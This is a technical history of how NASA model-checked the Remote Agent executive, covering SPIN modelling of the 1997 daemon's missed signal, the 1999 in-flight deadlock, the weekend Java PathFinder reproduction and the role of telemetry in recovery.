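Gerard Holzmann of Bell Laboratories designed SPIN. Holzmann (1997) traces it to programs from the early 1980s for checking protocols, the rules by which computers exchange messages. SPIN could not read the executive's Lisp code, so someone first had to describe the program in PROMELA, SPIN's own language. Holzmann explains in *Using SPIN* that a PROMELA model consists of processes that run independently and interact through messages or shared variables. In a model of the executive, a process can stand for a thread.

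SPIN treats each process as a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. For thread A in the flight loop, the states would include "about to compare the counters", "about to sleep" and "asleep". The whole model's state is the state of every process and the value of every variable.

From the starting state, SPIN picks one process at a time to take a step until it reaches a dead end or a state it has already visited. It then goes back to the last point where a different process could have moved and tries that instead. If it finds a violation, it produces an error trace listing every step that led there. Programmers can replay the trace in a simulator to study a failure that might take years to turn up in tests.

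A small example shows why this is feasible. If two threads each take 10 steps, a scheduler can interleave them in 20!/(10! × 10!) = 184,756 orders, and a test run tries only one. But each thread can be at only 11 positions, counting the start, so there are at most 11 × 11 = 121 combinations of positions. Many orders pass through the same combination, and SPIN has to examine it only once for each set of values the variables can have there.

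A third thread of 10 steps would raise the number of orders to more than five trillion, but the number of combinations only to 1,331. That is still 11 times as many as before, and every further thread multiplies the number again. When steps cannot affect each other, as when two processes each change a private variable, the result is the same in either order, so SPIN reduces the work by trying only one. Even so, a model has to be small. A complete search also requires a finite number of states, so the model cannot include a counter that rises forever. The 1997 model kept one of the executive's counts in a single byte, which can hold only 256 values.

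### From 3,000 lines of Lisp to 500 of PROMELA

The study was the first project of its kind for the newly created Automated Software Engineering group. Havelund and Visser write in *Program Model Checking as a New Trend* that the researchers also considered theorem provers, which help people construct mathematical proofs about a program. They decided that such proofs would take too long for a study of a couple of months, and they wanted to find errors rather than prove there were none. They chose SPIN because PROMELA resembles a programming language and because PROMELA processes can create new processes while the model runs, just as the executive created new tasks.

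The researchers selected the executive's bottom layer, which implemented its programming language, ESL. This layer's roughly 3,000 lines of Lisp provided much the same services as an ordinary operating system's thread libraries, with additions for controlling a spacecraft. An error in these services could affect almost any activity in a plan.

The code had no documentation and used many layers of macros, shorthand that Lisp expands into longer code before running it. To understand one line, a reader may have to work through several expansions. The researchers then had to express the code's behaviour in PROMELA, which has far fewer features than Lisp. *Formal analysis of a space-craft controller using SPIN* (Havelund, Lowry and Penix, 2001) reports that this experience led to the addition of inline procedures to SPIN. An inline procedure is a block of steps that a modeller writes once and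 can use in several places.

To keep the search manageable, the researchers modeled mainly the operations on one data structure, the lock table, and ignored most other details. They also limited the number of tasks and spacecraft conditions in the model. The model was about 500 lines long.

The researchers decided what to leave out of the model before they knew which properties they would check. Knowing the properties first usually helps, because a modeller can then leave out whatever is irrelevant to them. Ron Keesing and Barney Pell of the Remote Agent programming team explained parts of the executive and suggested properties, which the researchers stated only after simplifying the code.

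### The lock table, the database and the daemon

Many of the executive's tasks needed some condition of the spacecraft to hold while they ran. For example, a task that takes pictures needs the camera to stay on. The programmers called these conditions properties, but "condition" is clearer here because SPIN checks a different kind of property.

Two tasks may need opposite conditions, such as the camera on and the camera off. To prevent such conflicts, the executive required a task to lock a condition in the lock table before trying to achieve it. For example, a task that needed the camera on locked that condition and then switched the camera on if necessary. The task began its main work only after the table recorded that the condition had been achieved.

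The executive's database of the spacecraft's state listed the conditions that currently held on board. A condition counted as broken if

- at least one task had locked it
- the lock table recorded it as achieved
- the database showed that it no longer held.

The second requirement prevents false alarms. Without it, a camera that a task had reserved but not yet switched on would appear to have failed.

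A background thread, which the programmers called the daemon, compared the lock table with the database. If a condition had broken, it had to interrupt the tasks that depended on it. It slept most of the time, and any change in the lock table or the database was an event that woke it. Each kind of event had a counter, and the daemon stored the sum of the two counters from an earlier pass. Havelund and colleagues print the daemon's loop in both Lisp and PROMELA. In words, it does the following:

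1. Compare the lock table with the database, and start recovery if a condition has broken.
2. Add the two event counters together and compare the result with the stored sum.
3. If they differ, store the new sum and go back to step 1.
4. If they are equal, sleep until the next event and then go back to step 1.

Both counters only go up, so their sum changes whenever either one does. As in the flight loop, the comparison is meant to catch changes that arrive while the thread is busy, in this case with step 1.

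### What had to hold

The researchers checked two properties. One, the release property, was that "a task releases all of its locks before it terminates". They expressed it as an assertion, a statement that must be true whenever a process reaches it, and put this assertion at the end of each task in the model. If a task could reach that point while still holding a lock, SPIN would report how it got there.

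The abort property was about broken conditions. If the database contradicted an entry in the lock table, every task that relied on that entry had to terminate, either by itself or because the daemon aborted it. An assertion at one point in the program cannot express this, because the condition breaks at one time and the tasks end at another. The researchers therefore used linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events:

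□(property_broken → ◇tasks_informed)

The square means "at every moment" and the diamond means "now or at some later moment". The formula requires that whenever a condition is broken, the tasks that depend on it are eventually notified. In the model, a task counted as notified once it had ended.

To test such a formula, SPIN builds an automaton for its negation. Here, the automaton accepts any run in which a condition breaks and the tasks are never notified. SPIN steps through the automaton and the model together. If the automaton accepts a run of the model, that run violates the property, and SPIN reports it as the error trace.

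The formula sets no deadline, so a daemon that took a week to stop the tasks would satisfy it, although such a daemon would be useless on a spacecraft. SPIN reports a violation only if, in some run, the tasks are never notified of the broken condition.

### The five errors

Neither property held. Of the five errors found, one violated the release property, three violated the abort property, and the fifth was a minor inefficiency in which the executive ran some code twice instead of once. The first four were concurrency errors, which appear only when threads interleave in an order the programmer did not expect.

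The release error happened when a condition broke just as a task was releasing its lock on it. The daemon could interrupt the task before it had removed the lock, and the task then ended with the lock still in the table. If the lock was on "camera on", for example, any later task that needed the camera off might wait for a lock that no remaining task would release.

Havelund and colleagues call this error particularly nasty because the programmers had foreseen the danger. The executive would still release its locks if the daemon interrupted a task at any point except during the code that released them.

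Three errors violated the abort property. Havelund and colleagues describe in detail only the one in the daemon, because it had the same form as the flight fault.

They do not identify the code that ran twice, but the daemon's loop, as printed, has a flaw that could explain the repetition. When an event wakes the daemon, the sum of the counters is already higher than the stored sum. The daemon checks the lock table, finds that the sums differ, stores the new one and checks the table again before it can sleep. If it stored the new sum before checking the table, it would need only one check.

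Later accounts differ on the number of errors. Havelund and Visser count four, presumably because they leave out the inefficiency, while the summary of the 2001 paper describes all five as concurrency errors. The breakdown by property is the most specific and explains both totals.

The programmers confirmed that the five errors were in the Lisp code as well as the model, and that one of them revealed a major design flaw. They also thought they probably would not have found the errors any other way. This is hard to check for the five errors themselves, but thousands of ground runs did not reveal the flight fault, which had the same form as one of them.

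### How the daemon missed a change

The error trace from SPIN shows a badly timed change. In the following version, which uses invented numbers, the picture-taking task has locked and achieved "camera on". The current sum of the counters and the stored sum both start at 7.

| Step | What happens | Current sum | Stored sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The daemon compares the lock table with the database and finds no broken condition | 7 | 7 |
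| 2 | The daemon compares 7 with 7 and finds no new event, so its next step will be to sleep | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | The camera goes off. The database changes and signals an event, but the daemon is still awake, so the signal wakes nobody | 8 | 7 |
| 4 | The daemon goes to sleep | 8 | 7 |

The camera is now off, but the lock table still lists it as on, and the task keeps trying to take pictures. The counters show that an event has occurred, but the daemon will not read them again until another event wakes it.

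As in the flight loop, the same change would have been harmless if it had happened slightly earlier or later. The researchers suggested putting the comparison and the start of the sleep inside one critical section.

In practice, this error might often have caused only a delay. The next change in the database or the lock table, even one unrelated to the camera, would wake the daemon, which would then detect the broken condition. SPIN found a violation because it also explores runs in which no further change comes. On a spacecraft that thrusts for hours with little else happening, the next change could take a long time, and the task would meanwhile be working with a camera that was off.

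### The same gap in the flight code

Havelund and colleagues call the flight fault "exactly isomorphic" to the daemon's, which means that the two correspond part by part:

| Part | Daemon, 1997 | Flight code, 1999 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thread that misses the signal | The daemon | Thread A |
| What it waits for | A change in the database or the lock table | A request from thread B |
| Guard against missed signals | Compares the sum of two counters with a stored sum | Compares one counter with a stored copy |
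| Unprotected gap | Between the comparison and the sleep | Between the comparison and the sleep |
| Source of the missed signal | A change on board the spacecraft | Thread B |
| Result | The daemon sleeps while a condition is broken | Both threads sleep |
| What can end the sleep | Any later change in the database or the lock table | Only another request, which B cannot send |
| Repair | One critical section around the comparison and the sleep | The same |

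The flight code contained exactly the same mistake that the researchers had first found in the daemon, but it was more dangerous there. The daemon received events from many sources, so a later event could make up for one it missed. In flight, a single missed request stopped both threads for good.

The flight fault would also have been easier to find in one respect. To catch the daemon's error, somebody had to think of the abort property and write it as a formula. SPIN checks for deadlocks by default, so a model that included threads A and B could have exposed the flight fault without a stated property.

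During its first day in control of the spacecraft, the Remote Agent ran into the kind of coincidence shown in the study's error trace for the daemon, in which a change arrives between two neighbouring instructions. Before the flight, a busy programmer could have dismissed that trace as too unlikely to matter.

### Cost

Two researchers spent six weeks building the model (12 person-weeks), and verification took about another week. Across the different versions of the model, SPIN typically explored 3,000 to 200,000 states, using 0.5 to 20 seconds and 2 to 7 megabytes of memory.

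By comparison, the Remote Agent's formal tests took four half-time engineers roughly 52 person-weeks. Modelling one layer of one component therefore took nearly a quarter as much work as all of those tests. A testing team with so little time could hardly have modelled the rest of the executive too, let alone repeated the work for each release.

Havelund and Visser report that the hardest parts were understanding the Lisp code and translating it into PROMELA, while deciding what to leave out was less of a problem than one might expect. They thought that a programmer who already knew the code could perhaps have done the whole study in a day, with an automatic translator and some help in simplifying the program. This estimate was untested, but it led the group to develop Java PathFinder, which translates Java programs into PROMELA.

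### What a clean result would have meant

Even if SPIN had found no errors, the Lisp code could still have contained some. The search was exhaustive only for the PROMELA model, which the researchers had made by simplifying the program through informal reasoning. They had no proof that the model preserved every error in the code, and they acknowledge that they may have left some out.

In the PROMELA model, the daemon's comparison and sleep are separate steps, so SPIN could let the environment act between them. If the researchers had combined the two into a single step, which might seem harmless, the model would have had no such gap. SPIN would then have reported that this part of the daemon worked correctly, even though the error was still in the executive.

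The limit on tasks and conditions could also hide errors. If a fault needs three tasks to compete for the same lock, a model with two tasks will never show it. Apart from deadlocks, SPIN could report only violations of the two properties it had been given. For instance, it would have missed an error in which the executive released its locks and stopped the right tasks but sent commands in the wrong order.

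These limits matter much less for the errors the study found. A simplified model can produce false alarms because it may allow a sequence of steps that the real program rules out. The researchers could check for this by following each error trace through the Lisp code, and every error was there too. The study is therefore good evidence that the executive had these faults, though only weak evidence that it had no others.

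The 1997 study also covered only the core services. The code that ran plans was in another part of the executive, so even a perfect model of the core services would not have included the loop that failed in flight.

### Why the finding did not prevent the deadlock

Havelund and colleagues give two reasons for not extending the study to the rest of the executive, where it might have revealed the fault before the flight. First, the study was meant to evaluate model checking, not to validate the Remote Agent, and the group had neither the assignment nor the people for a full analysis. Second, the faulty code was written after the study ended.

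The second reason is more important. Even with enough people to check every line of the executive in the spring of 1997, the group would have missed the fault because the loop containing it did not exist yet. To catch it, the group would have had to repeat the analysis as the code changed, which in 1997 meant weeks of manual work each time.

Havelund and colleagues write that the error was "reintroduced" in another subsystem. The code there was new, so a programmer evidently made the same mistake again rather than undoing a repair. A critical section in the daemon protected only the daemon, so programmers could still write the same comparison and sleep elsewhere.

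A simple text search might have prevented the deadlock. Both faulty loops read an event counter through a function named "event-count", so searching for that name would have listed the places where programmers were testing the counters by hand. The team could then have checked each one for a missing critical section without building a model. But the search would have had to take place after the new loop was written, and somebody would have had to recognise the daemon's error as one that programmers were likely to repeat.

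That is easier to see now than it was in 1997, when the missed event was just one of several errors in the same report. The people closest to the code knew about it. Garret answered the group's error reports, and Keesing and Pell had helped with the study. Garret does not mention, in his later account of how the flight fault arose, whether anyone had told the programmer responsible about the gap in the daemon.

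## The weekend test of model checking after the flight

On the morning of Friday 21 May, the day of the Remote Agent's second run, the experiment team gave the executive's source code to the Automated Software Engineering group at NASA Ames, which had done the 1997 study. The group had heard on Tuesday that something had gone wrong in flight and had offered to help. The team had since found the fault itself, so it instead challenged the group to see "how long it would take for formal methods to come up with it", according to Havelund and colleagues. The team did not tell the group where the fault was.

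The group decided that afternoon to finish by Monday, when the experiment team would return from mission control at JPL, because after that, people who knew the answer might influence the search without meaning to. A weekend was also a realistic limit, since a mission with a spacecraft in trouble would need an answer in about that time.

The group called this a "clean room" experiment because they worked without contact with the people who had debugged the flight. However, they already knew that spacecraft data had been enough for that team to identify the bug, and they had received the early message about a handshake between the planner and the executive.

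### Two groups and 700 lines

The researchers split into an inspection group and a modelling group. The inspection group began reading the code on Friday afternoon and picked out roughly 700 lines that looked questionable, but was not sure they contained the fault. On Saturday afternoon, it gave these lines to the modelling group and explained how the code was organised, but did not say which part it suspected.

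The modelling group spent most of its time trying to understand the code, which Pecheur, who took part in the study, calls the hardest part. The finished model was two pages of Java. Writing it took about two hours according to Havelund and colleagues, or three according to Pecheur. On Sunday morning, the model checker reported a deadlock in the model, which turned out to be the one that had stopped the Remote Agent five days earlier.

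The modelling group was supposed to work without hints, but members of both groups noticed that the loop resembled the daemon in which they had found a missed signal in 1997. Havelund and colleagues write that this "contributed greatly" to narrowing the work down to one potential problem. The modelling group therefore suspected a particular error before it built anything, which is why two pages were enough.

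### Java PathFinder as it was in 1999

The model was in Java because the group could now use Java PathFinder, the Java-to-PROMELA translator it had built after the 1997 study. The translator accepted a large part of Java. It consisted of 6,000 lines of Lisp and had taken eight months to develop. The group also used it on a 1,500-line game server and two NASA data-transfer protocols.

Java suited this work because threads are part of the language. Only one thread at a time can run synchronized operations on a given Java object. A thread can also sleep on an object until another thread wakes it. Java PathFinder reproduced these rules in PROMELA.

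Java PathFinder could not read the executive's Lisp, so the modelling group had to translate the suspicious code into Java by hand, a step the tool was supposed to make unnecessary. Havelund and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that they had not built a similar tool for Lisp because its future at NASA was questionable. The weekend therefore tested Java as a convenient language for writing models, but not the automatic translation of flight code.

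### How the group modelled the loop

The Java program contained two events and two tasks, with the tasks representing threads A and B. Each event had a counter and two synchronized operations, one for waiting and one for signalling, and each task kept its own copy of the counter it was watching. The group left out the work that A did between receiving a request and replying, along with the rest of the Remote Agent.

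Havelund and colleagues print only A's task. Visser (2006), a member of the group, later published a version with both tasks. In it, B signals a request, compares the reply counter with its own copy, and goes to sleep if the two are equal. If they differ, or once it wakes up, B stores the new value and sends the next request. B has the same unprotected gap as A in this model, but that doesn't establish whether B's flight code had it too.

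In SPIN's error trace, a request arrived after A's comparison but before A went to sleep, as expected. It was important to check the trace because Visser's version can also deadlock for another reason. If B starts first, it may send its request before A has made its first copy of the counter. A then copies 1, compares 1 with 1 and goes to sleep, while B sleeps waiting for a reply. A critical section around the comparison and the sleep would not prevent this. The real executive may have started its threads in an order that ruled it out, so finding only this second deadlock would have proved little about the flight.

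### Replacing the counter

As in 1997, a counter that rises forever would have made a complete search impossible. Suppose A and B complete one exchange and return to where they started. Both counters and both copies are now 1 instead of 0, so this is a new state. Each further exchange raises them again, so the search never runs out of new states.

Visser notes in the comments to his program that Java PathFinder can still find the deadlock with an unlimited counter, provided it does not follow one endless series of successful exchanges. To avoid this, he suggests searching in a different order or choosing the next step at random. But neither method would let the tool finish searching a repaired program and report that the deadlock was gone.

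Over the weekend, the group made the counter count modulo 3, so that it ran 0, 1, 2 and then returned to 0. The two counters and two copies then have at most 3⁴ = 81 combinations of values. The risk is that after a thread misses exactly three signals, the counter is back at its earlier value and the thread acts as if it had missed none. Havelund and colleagues had no proof that errors in the original program would still appear with this shortcut.

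Limiting the request counter to three values was safe in Visser's version. B sends its next request only after A has replied to the last one, so the counter can never be more than one ahead of A's copy, and three values are enough to tell "the same" from "one ahead". This argument would fail if a third thread could signal the same event at any time.

The group later built a tool that removed the numbers altogether, using predicate abstraction. A predicate is a statement that is either true or false. A's loop checks only whether the counter equals the stored copy, so the tool can delete both numbers and keep the predicate "A's copy equals the counter".

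The predicate is difficult to keep up to date. When B signals, the original program adds 1 to the counter. If the predicate was true, it becomes false. If it was already false, its new value depends on which number was larger, and the simplified program no longer has either number. The search would have to try both possibilities. In one of them, a second request would make the numbers equal again, as if the first had never arrived, which cannot happen in the real program.

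A second predicate, "A's copy is at least as large as the counter", provides the missing information:

| A's copy before B signals | "Equal" | "At least as large" | After the counter goes up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same as the counter | true | true | The copy is lower, so both are false |
| Lower than the counter | false | false | The copy is still lower, so both stay false |
| Higher than the counter | false | true | The two may be equal or not, so the search tries both |

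The last row never applies, because A's copy cannot get ahead of the counter it was copied from. The user still had to choose which variables to remove and which predicates to add. The tool then worked out the updates with a program that checks whether logical statements are always true, and generated a new Java program with a finite number of states.

Unlike the modulo 3 counter, this method guarantees that the simplified program can do everything the original Java program can, though it may also do more. Visser, Havelund and colleagues explain in *Model Checking Programs* that a property that holds on every path of the simplified program therefore also holds in the original, but an error may be a false alarm. They deal with false alarms by looking first for errors on paths where the search never had to try both possibilities. Any such path also exists in the original program, so an error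 on it is real.

### What the weekend showed

People found the suspicious loop by reading the code, and SPIN then proved that the Java version of it could deadlock. Havelund and colleagues say they had only a suspicion until they ran the model. The proof was still useful, because for a programmer who trusted the counter, an error trace of a few steps is much more convincing than a colleague's suspicion.

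The weekend test also showed that a check can be quick once someone suspects a particular part of the code. The modelling took two or three hours, compared with 12 person-weeks in 1997. Most of the difference probably came from the size of the task, since the researchers had no particular part in mind when they started in 1997. They also had more experience by 1999, and Java was easier to write than PROMELA, but a single experiment cannot separate these effects.

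The group had wanted to know whether its methods could have discovered the bug before the flight, and the weekend test is weaker evidence for that. Before the flight, nobody could have told the group that the executive contained a deadlock or that a handshake was involved. These hints helped the inspection group decide what to read and gave it a reason to keep looking until something turned up. If it had left the loop out of its 700 lines, SPIN could not have found the fault. The fault was also nearly identical to one that the researchers had already seen. We can therefore conclude little from the weekend about how they would have done with an unfamiliar fault, or with the whole executive and no hints.

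Visser and colleagues report that the same pattern of comparing and waiting occurred in several places in the code, and that the programmers had put a critical section around all but one of them. They call the missing critical section "simply an omission". So the executive's programmers knew the remedy and failed to apply it once, which is a simpler explanation than general ignorance of the problem. This makes an earlier discovery look more feasible. The unprotected loop would have stood out in a text search for the event counters. Even modelling each of these places would have been practical, since ten places at three hours each would take 30 hours, less than one engineer's working week.

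Visser and colleagues also call the thread that missed the signal "Planner" and the other "Executive", and they label the omitted work as generating a plan. This supports the version in which the planner took part in the handshake. However, the same group had received the early message about a planner process, so these labels are not independent evidence against the experiment team's statement that both threads belonged to the executive.

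The experiment team had found the fault without a model checker, but it wrote in its report, quoted by Havelund and colleagues, that the incident "provides a strong impetus for research on formal verification of flight critical systems".

### The deadlock as a test case

The Ames group soon replaced the translator with a new Java PathFinder that ran compiled Java programs directly. It had its own virtual machine, the software that executes Java instructions, and could return to an earlier point in a program's run and let a different thread run from there. The virtual machine let it handle the whole language, including features that PROMELA lacks, such as decimal numbers. SPIN was still at least ten times faster, however. Visser and colleagues thought their tool could eventually analyse programs of up to 10,000 lines, but called it naive to expect model checking to handle 100,000.

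They used the Remote Agent deadlock to show how other methods could guide the search. First they added more threads to the Java program to make it resemble the real system. Then they ran it once with Eraser, a method from Compaq for detecting unprotected access to shared data. Eraser records which locks a thread holds each time it uses a variable, and warns if no single lock protects every use, even if nothing went wrong in that run.

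In this program, B held the event's lock when it raised the counter, but A read the counter without holding any lock. Eraser reported this immediately. Java PathFinder then searched only the threads involved in the warning and found the deadlock, all within 25 seconds.

This is closer to finding the fault unaided, because Eraser could detect it without anyone suspecting it and without a deadlock occurring. But Eraser ran on a program that people had built around a known fault, and it caught the fault only because A read the counter directly. If A had read the counter through a synchronized operation, every use would have been protected and Eraser would have given no warning. The deadlock would have remained, because A's comparison and sleep would still have been separate steps.

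Missed signals also occur in software outside spacecraft. The presentation *Using Java PathFinder for Program Understanding and Defect Visualization* describes a search for an occasional deadlock in a large web application. Java PathFinder found three pairs of missed signals among 18 threads in nearly four hours. People first had to replace parts of the application with simpler substitutes, much as the Ames group had reduced the executive to one loop.

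### Checking other spacecraft software

The conventional flight software on Deep Space 1 had timing faults of its own. In *Using SPIN Model Checking for Flight Software Verification*, Glück and Holzmann (2002) examined two of its modules by running the original C code under SPIN's control. They started with a known defect, in which a command to purge stored data could get lost when a message buffer was full. SPIN found it within seconds. It also found that a steady stream of more urgent messages could postpone the purge forever.

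The other module ran sequences of commands sent from Earth. One thread checked whether a command was valid, and another carried it out. Suppose the module accepts a command to deactivate an active sequence. If a command to activate it again arrives before the module has carried out the first, the module rejects the new command because the sequence still appears to be active. The deactivation then goes ahead, and the sequence stays off. As in the executive's loop, the program tests a condition and acts on the result later, when the condition may have changed.

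Glück and Holzmann had a tool that could extract a model from C code automatically, letting engineers repeat the check whenever the code changed. They barely needed it for these two modules. They wrote the top-level control by hand, left the remaining procedures in C, and added a small library that imitated the spacecraft's hardware by returning random responses. This avoided most of the translation that had taken so long in 1997, but SPIN could not interrupt a C procedure halfway through, so the check would have missed a fault that depended on such an interruption.

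Planning models are easier to translate because they already consist of activities and conditions. In *Automated Testing of Planning Models*, Havelund, Groce and colleagues built a translator to PROMELA for the models used by ASPEN, the planner on Earth Observing One. They then used SPIN to check the claim that no plan of a certain kind existed, so any counterexample was such a plan. In a small planetary rover example, SPIN produced a plan in which the rover sent its drilling results before it had drilled anything, because the model did not require the data buffer to be full. Engineers might inspect about 100 plans by hand, while the researchers estimated that SPIN could analyse billions. Their translation kept the order of activities but not their duration, so it could not reveal a plan that failed only because an activity took too long.

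Pecheur describes a similar translator for Livingstone's models, which engineers at NASA's Kennedy Space Center used for a system meant to make propellant on Mars. They could state a property in Livingstone's notation and check it without learning the model checker's language. On larger projects, engineers have mostly checked particular parts. SPIN's website lists selected algorithms from Cassini, the Mars Exploration Rovers and Deep Impact, including the one that transferred control between Cassini's two main computers.

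*Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025) studies experimentally how language models can help with verification, and *The 4/δ Bound* (2025) concerns the design of predictable systems that combine a language model with a verifier. The group at Ames could most obviously have used a language model to explain the Lisp and draft the two pages of Java. Somebody would still have had to compare the draft with the original. If the draft contained a deadlock that the executive did not, the error trace would have helped people discover the mistake. But a language model might also have added the missing critical section, since every similar loop in the executive had one. SPIN would then have found no deadlock, even though the fault was still in the flight code.

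## What readable plans and telemetry contributed to recovery

Nayak and colleagues write that the surprises of May 1999 let them demonstrate several benefits of the Remote Agent, including "the ability to query the system to understand its state". This suggests a stronger claim, that the experiment recovered from the deadlock because the program was legible. Legible here means that people could read the program's plan, follow what it was doing through its event packets, and see Livingstone's estimate of the state of the hardware.

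The claim is hard to test because the deadlock happened in flight only once, and members of the team wrote most of the accounts. But the week's events give some idea of how people would have managed without each kind of help. The spacecraft was never in danger, so the team only had to save the experiment by the end of the week.

### Noticing that something was missing

At 7 a.m. on Tuesday 18 May, the ion engine was thrusting normally, but the plan called for it to stop. The onboard planner had chosen the shutdown time, not a controller, so people needed the plan or a prediction based on it to know that the shutdown was overdue.

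Without the plan, the team would have noticed the stall later, but perhaps still in time. The scenario was due to end at about 11 a.m. on Wednesday, 28 hours after the team actually noticed the problem, and by then the silence would have been obvious. The team took roughly a day after noticing the stall to write and test a new scenario. If they had started on Wednesday morning, they could have had it ready on Thursday, a day before the second run but after the meeting at which the project approved that run.

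The plan also helped people decide when to watch, since they needed to know roughly when key events were due. In the second rehearsal, the operations team monitored the key events of the two-day scenario and took breaks in between. Nayak and colleagues found that this worked without overtaxing the operators, and they used a similar approach in flight.

On Tuesday, the event packets mainly saved time by letting the team compare the plan with what had happened. Without them, heartbeats and the spacecraft's ordinary telemetry would still have shown that the Remote Agent was running and that the engine was on, but the team could not have told immediately whether the executive had missed one command or stopped carrying out the plan. To find out, they could have waited to see whether the next turn took place, or sent the executive a query.

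The readable plans and telemetry were harder to replace on Friday 21 May, when a lost message kept the engine from starting. The run continued without the engine and ended a few hours later, so the team had no stalled program to inspect. Without a record of the messages, they might have known only that the engine had not started.

People who had not written the Remote Agent could also use its records. Bernard and colleagues report that, before the flight, engineers responsible for the spacecraft's subsystems reviewed traces of the standard scenarios for improper commands. An engineer who knew the camera could presumably judge the commands sent to it without knowing how the planner searched or how the executive's threads were scheduled.

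### Finding the cause

The team used the executive's low-level commands to check what the stalled program was doing. The model-checking group at Ames later showed roughly how the search might have gone without those commands. The group had the source code but no spacecraft data, and it found the fault in about 40 hours, from Friday afternoon to Sunday morning. At that pace, a search that began at 7 a.m. on Tuesday would have ended late on Wednesday night.

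This comparison is only rough. The Remote Agent's developers knew the code much better than the Ames group did, so they might have been faster, but the group had a hint and recognised an error from its 1997 study. The low-level commands probably saved the team a day or so, though the diagnosis might have been possible without them.

The source code and the people who had written it were more essential. The executive's replies could show that two threads were waiting for each other, but not why. To explain that, the developers had to find the place in the code where a signal could be lost, which they did on Tuesday afternoon.

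The project refused the patch, so the fault was not repaired in flight, but the discovery changed what people could expect from a second run. If a step found in every plan with thrust had caused the executive to stall, Friday's run would probably have stalled at the same point. Once the team knew that the fault depended on the order in which threads ran, it could argue that a repeat was unlikely and prepare a procedure in case one occurred.

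The unpatched program ran for six hours on Friday without a deadlock, so stopping it and restarting it with new goals was enough to resume the experiment. The diagnosis gave the project a reason to allow the restart. Without the diagnosis, the project would have had to approve a second run of a program that had failed for unknown reasons.

The recovery also needed the people who wrote the software, because the Remote Agent as a whole was harder to read than its plans. The team had divided the work by component, so the planner, the executive and Livingstone each had their own description of the ion engine, written by different people. Bernard and colleagues admit that fully understanding how the Remote Agent commanded a device required talking to three specialists.

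### Time to investigate

The team could spend about nine hours investigating the stalled program because the spacecraft was healthy and controllers could switch the program off. Otherwise, controllers would have had good reason to stop the run early, which would have lost the state of the threads.

This extra time had little to do with legibility, because the off switch would have worked just as well on a program nobody could read. Telemetry showed that the spacecraft was healthy, but much of that information came from the conventional flight software.

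Readable plans and telemetry therefore sped up the recovery, but they were probably not essential to it. The plan, the packets and the low-level commands each saved between a few hours and a day, and the team could partly make up for losing one by using the others. Without two of them, the combined delays might have pushed the new scenario past Friday. With a month instead of a week, the team could probably have completed the experiment with much poorer displays.

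### Three anomalies compared

The deadlock was one of three unplanned problems that week. The others were the planner's unexpected backtracking on Monday and the lost message on Friday.

| | Planner's search, 17 May | Deadlock, 18 May | Lost message, 21 May |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What people noticed | More backtracking than in the ground run | The engine was still on after its planned shutdown | The engine did not start |
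| What narrowed the problem down | A graph of both searches | Event packets and heartbeats, then replies to low-level commands | The record of messages between the programs |
| How far this got them | The two planners probably had different inputs | Two threads were waiting for each other | One message had not been sent or had not arrived |
| Cause | Different asteroid files on the spacecraft and the testbed | A missing critical section | Unknown |
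| Where the team found it | In the files | In the source code | Nowhere |

In all three cases, telemetry quickly narrowed the search but never contained the cause. The team explained the first problem by looking at a data file on Monday and the second by looking at the source code on Tuesday.

The file and the code were still available to inspect, and so were the two sleeping threads, because a deadlocked program stays in the state that shows what went wrong. A lost message leaves much less evidence. By the time anyone examined the record on Friday, the rest of the program had continued running after the loss.

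More telemetry might have further narrowed down what happened to the missing message, which should have travelled from the flight software through the RAX manager to the Remote Agent. Suppose each of the three had counted such messages. Counts of 41, 40 and 40 would mean that one message was lost before it reached the manager, and counts of 41, 41 and 40 would mean that it was lost afterwards. If all three counts were 40 when there should have been 41, the flight software never sent it. The telemetry packets to Earth already carried numbers that revealed gaps, but the reports mention nothing similar for these internal messages.

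Even these counts would only have shown where the loss occurred. To explain it, someone would still have had to find a fault in the code at that point, perhaps another timing fault.

### What people could not read from the displays

The deadlock was in the software that ran the plan, so it did not appear in the plan itself. The plan had timelines for the camera, the engine, the spacecraft's attitude and even some of the executive's own tasks, such as requesting the next plan, but none for the threads that executed it. An engineer could have checked every token and constraint in the plan on Tuesday morning without finding the fault.

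The team needed a list of the threads and what each was waiting for, and had to request it. A more detailed plan would not have supplied this information. If the executive had sent such a list every half hour, people could have seen the two waiting threads without sending any commands, but they would still have had to distinguish a deadlock from one of the executive's ordinary long waits.

A readable display can also be wrong, as ExecView sometimes was when packets were missing. Livingstone's estimate could be false even when every packet arrived, and the simulated failures depended on such false estimates. On Monday, Livingstone diagnosed the camera switch as stuck, and the hardware display presumably marked it as broken, although the real switch had not failed. The false diagnosis did no harm because everyone on the ground knew about it.

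On Friday, the lost message produced an unplanned false estimate of the engine's state. The ground copy of Livingstone could not have served as a check because it worked from values that the on-board copy had sent. To discover the error, people had to compare the estimate with independent data, such as the engine's own telemetry.

An explicit estimate is easy to correct. One of the experiment's objectives was for controllers to update Livingstone's estimate by command. In the six-day scenario, for example, they would have updated it to show that the camera switch was working again. The reports don't mention anyone correcting the estimate of the engine's state this way on Friday.

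Bernard and colleagues describe a later version of Livingstone that could correct some errors itself. It kept track of several likely states instead of one. If a new reading ruled them all out, it went back over the earlier commands and looked for another explanation. After a lost message, this version might have been just as wrong at first, but it could have recovered once a later reading contradicted its estimate.

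Being able to read a system's parts also does not make its overall behaviour predictable. Bernard and colleagues concede that nobody had a method for characterising how the Remote Agent would behave in new situations. The difficulty was that parts of a model could interact unexpectedly, and the people who wrote them might have made conflicting assumptions without recording them. Before the flight, for example, certain combinations of timings had made the planner thrash.

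### Would conventional software with good logs have done as well?

The team could arguably have recovered in this way without a planner. A conventional sequence gives the exact time at which the engine should stop, so a missed shutdown would be even easier to notice. A program written in C can also record events and report what its threads are waiting for. Bernard and colleagues write that the Remote Agent's autonomy was "not qualitatively different" from that of fault protection or attitude control, which also respond to the spacecraft's state without waiting for the ground.

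Once the team knew that the executive had stalled, the plan was of little further use in finding the cause. The team relied on message records, a way to query the program, and developers who could read the code. With the same resources, they could have diagnosed a deadlock in a conventional program just as quickly.

The symptom of the stall on Tuesday was that something had not happened. A log lists only what has happened, so to notice the stall, people also needed a separate description of what should happen. A conventional sequence provides one because people write it in advance.

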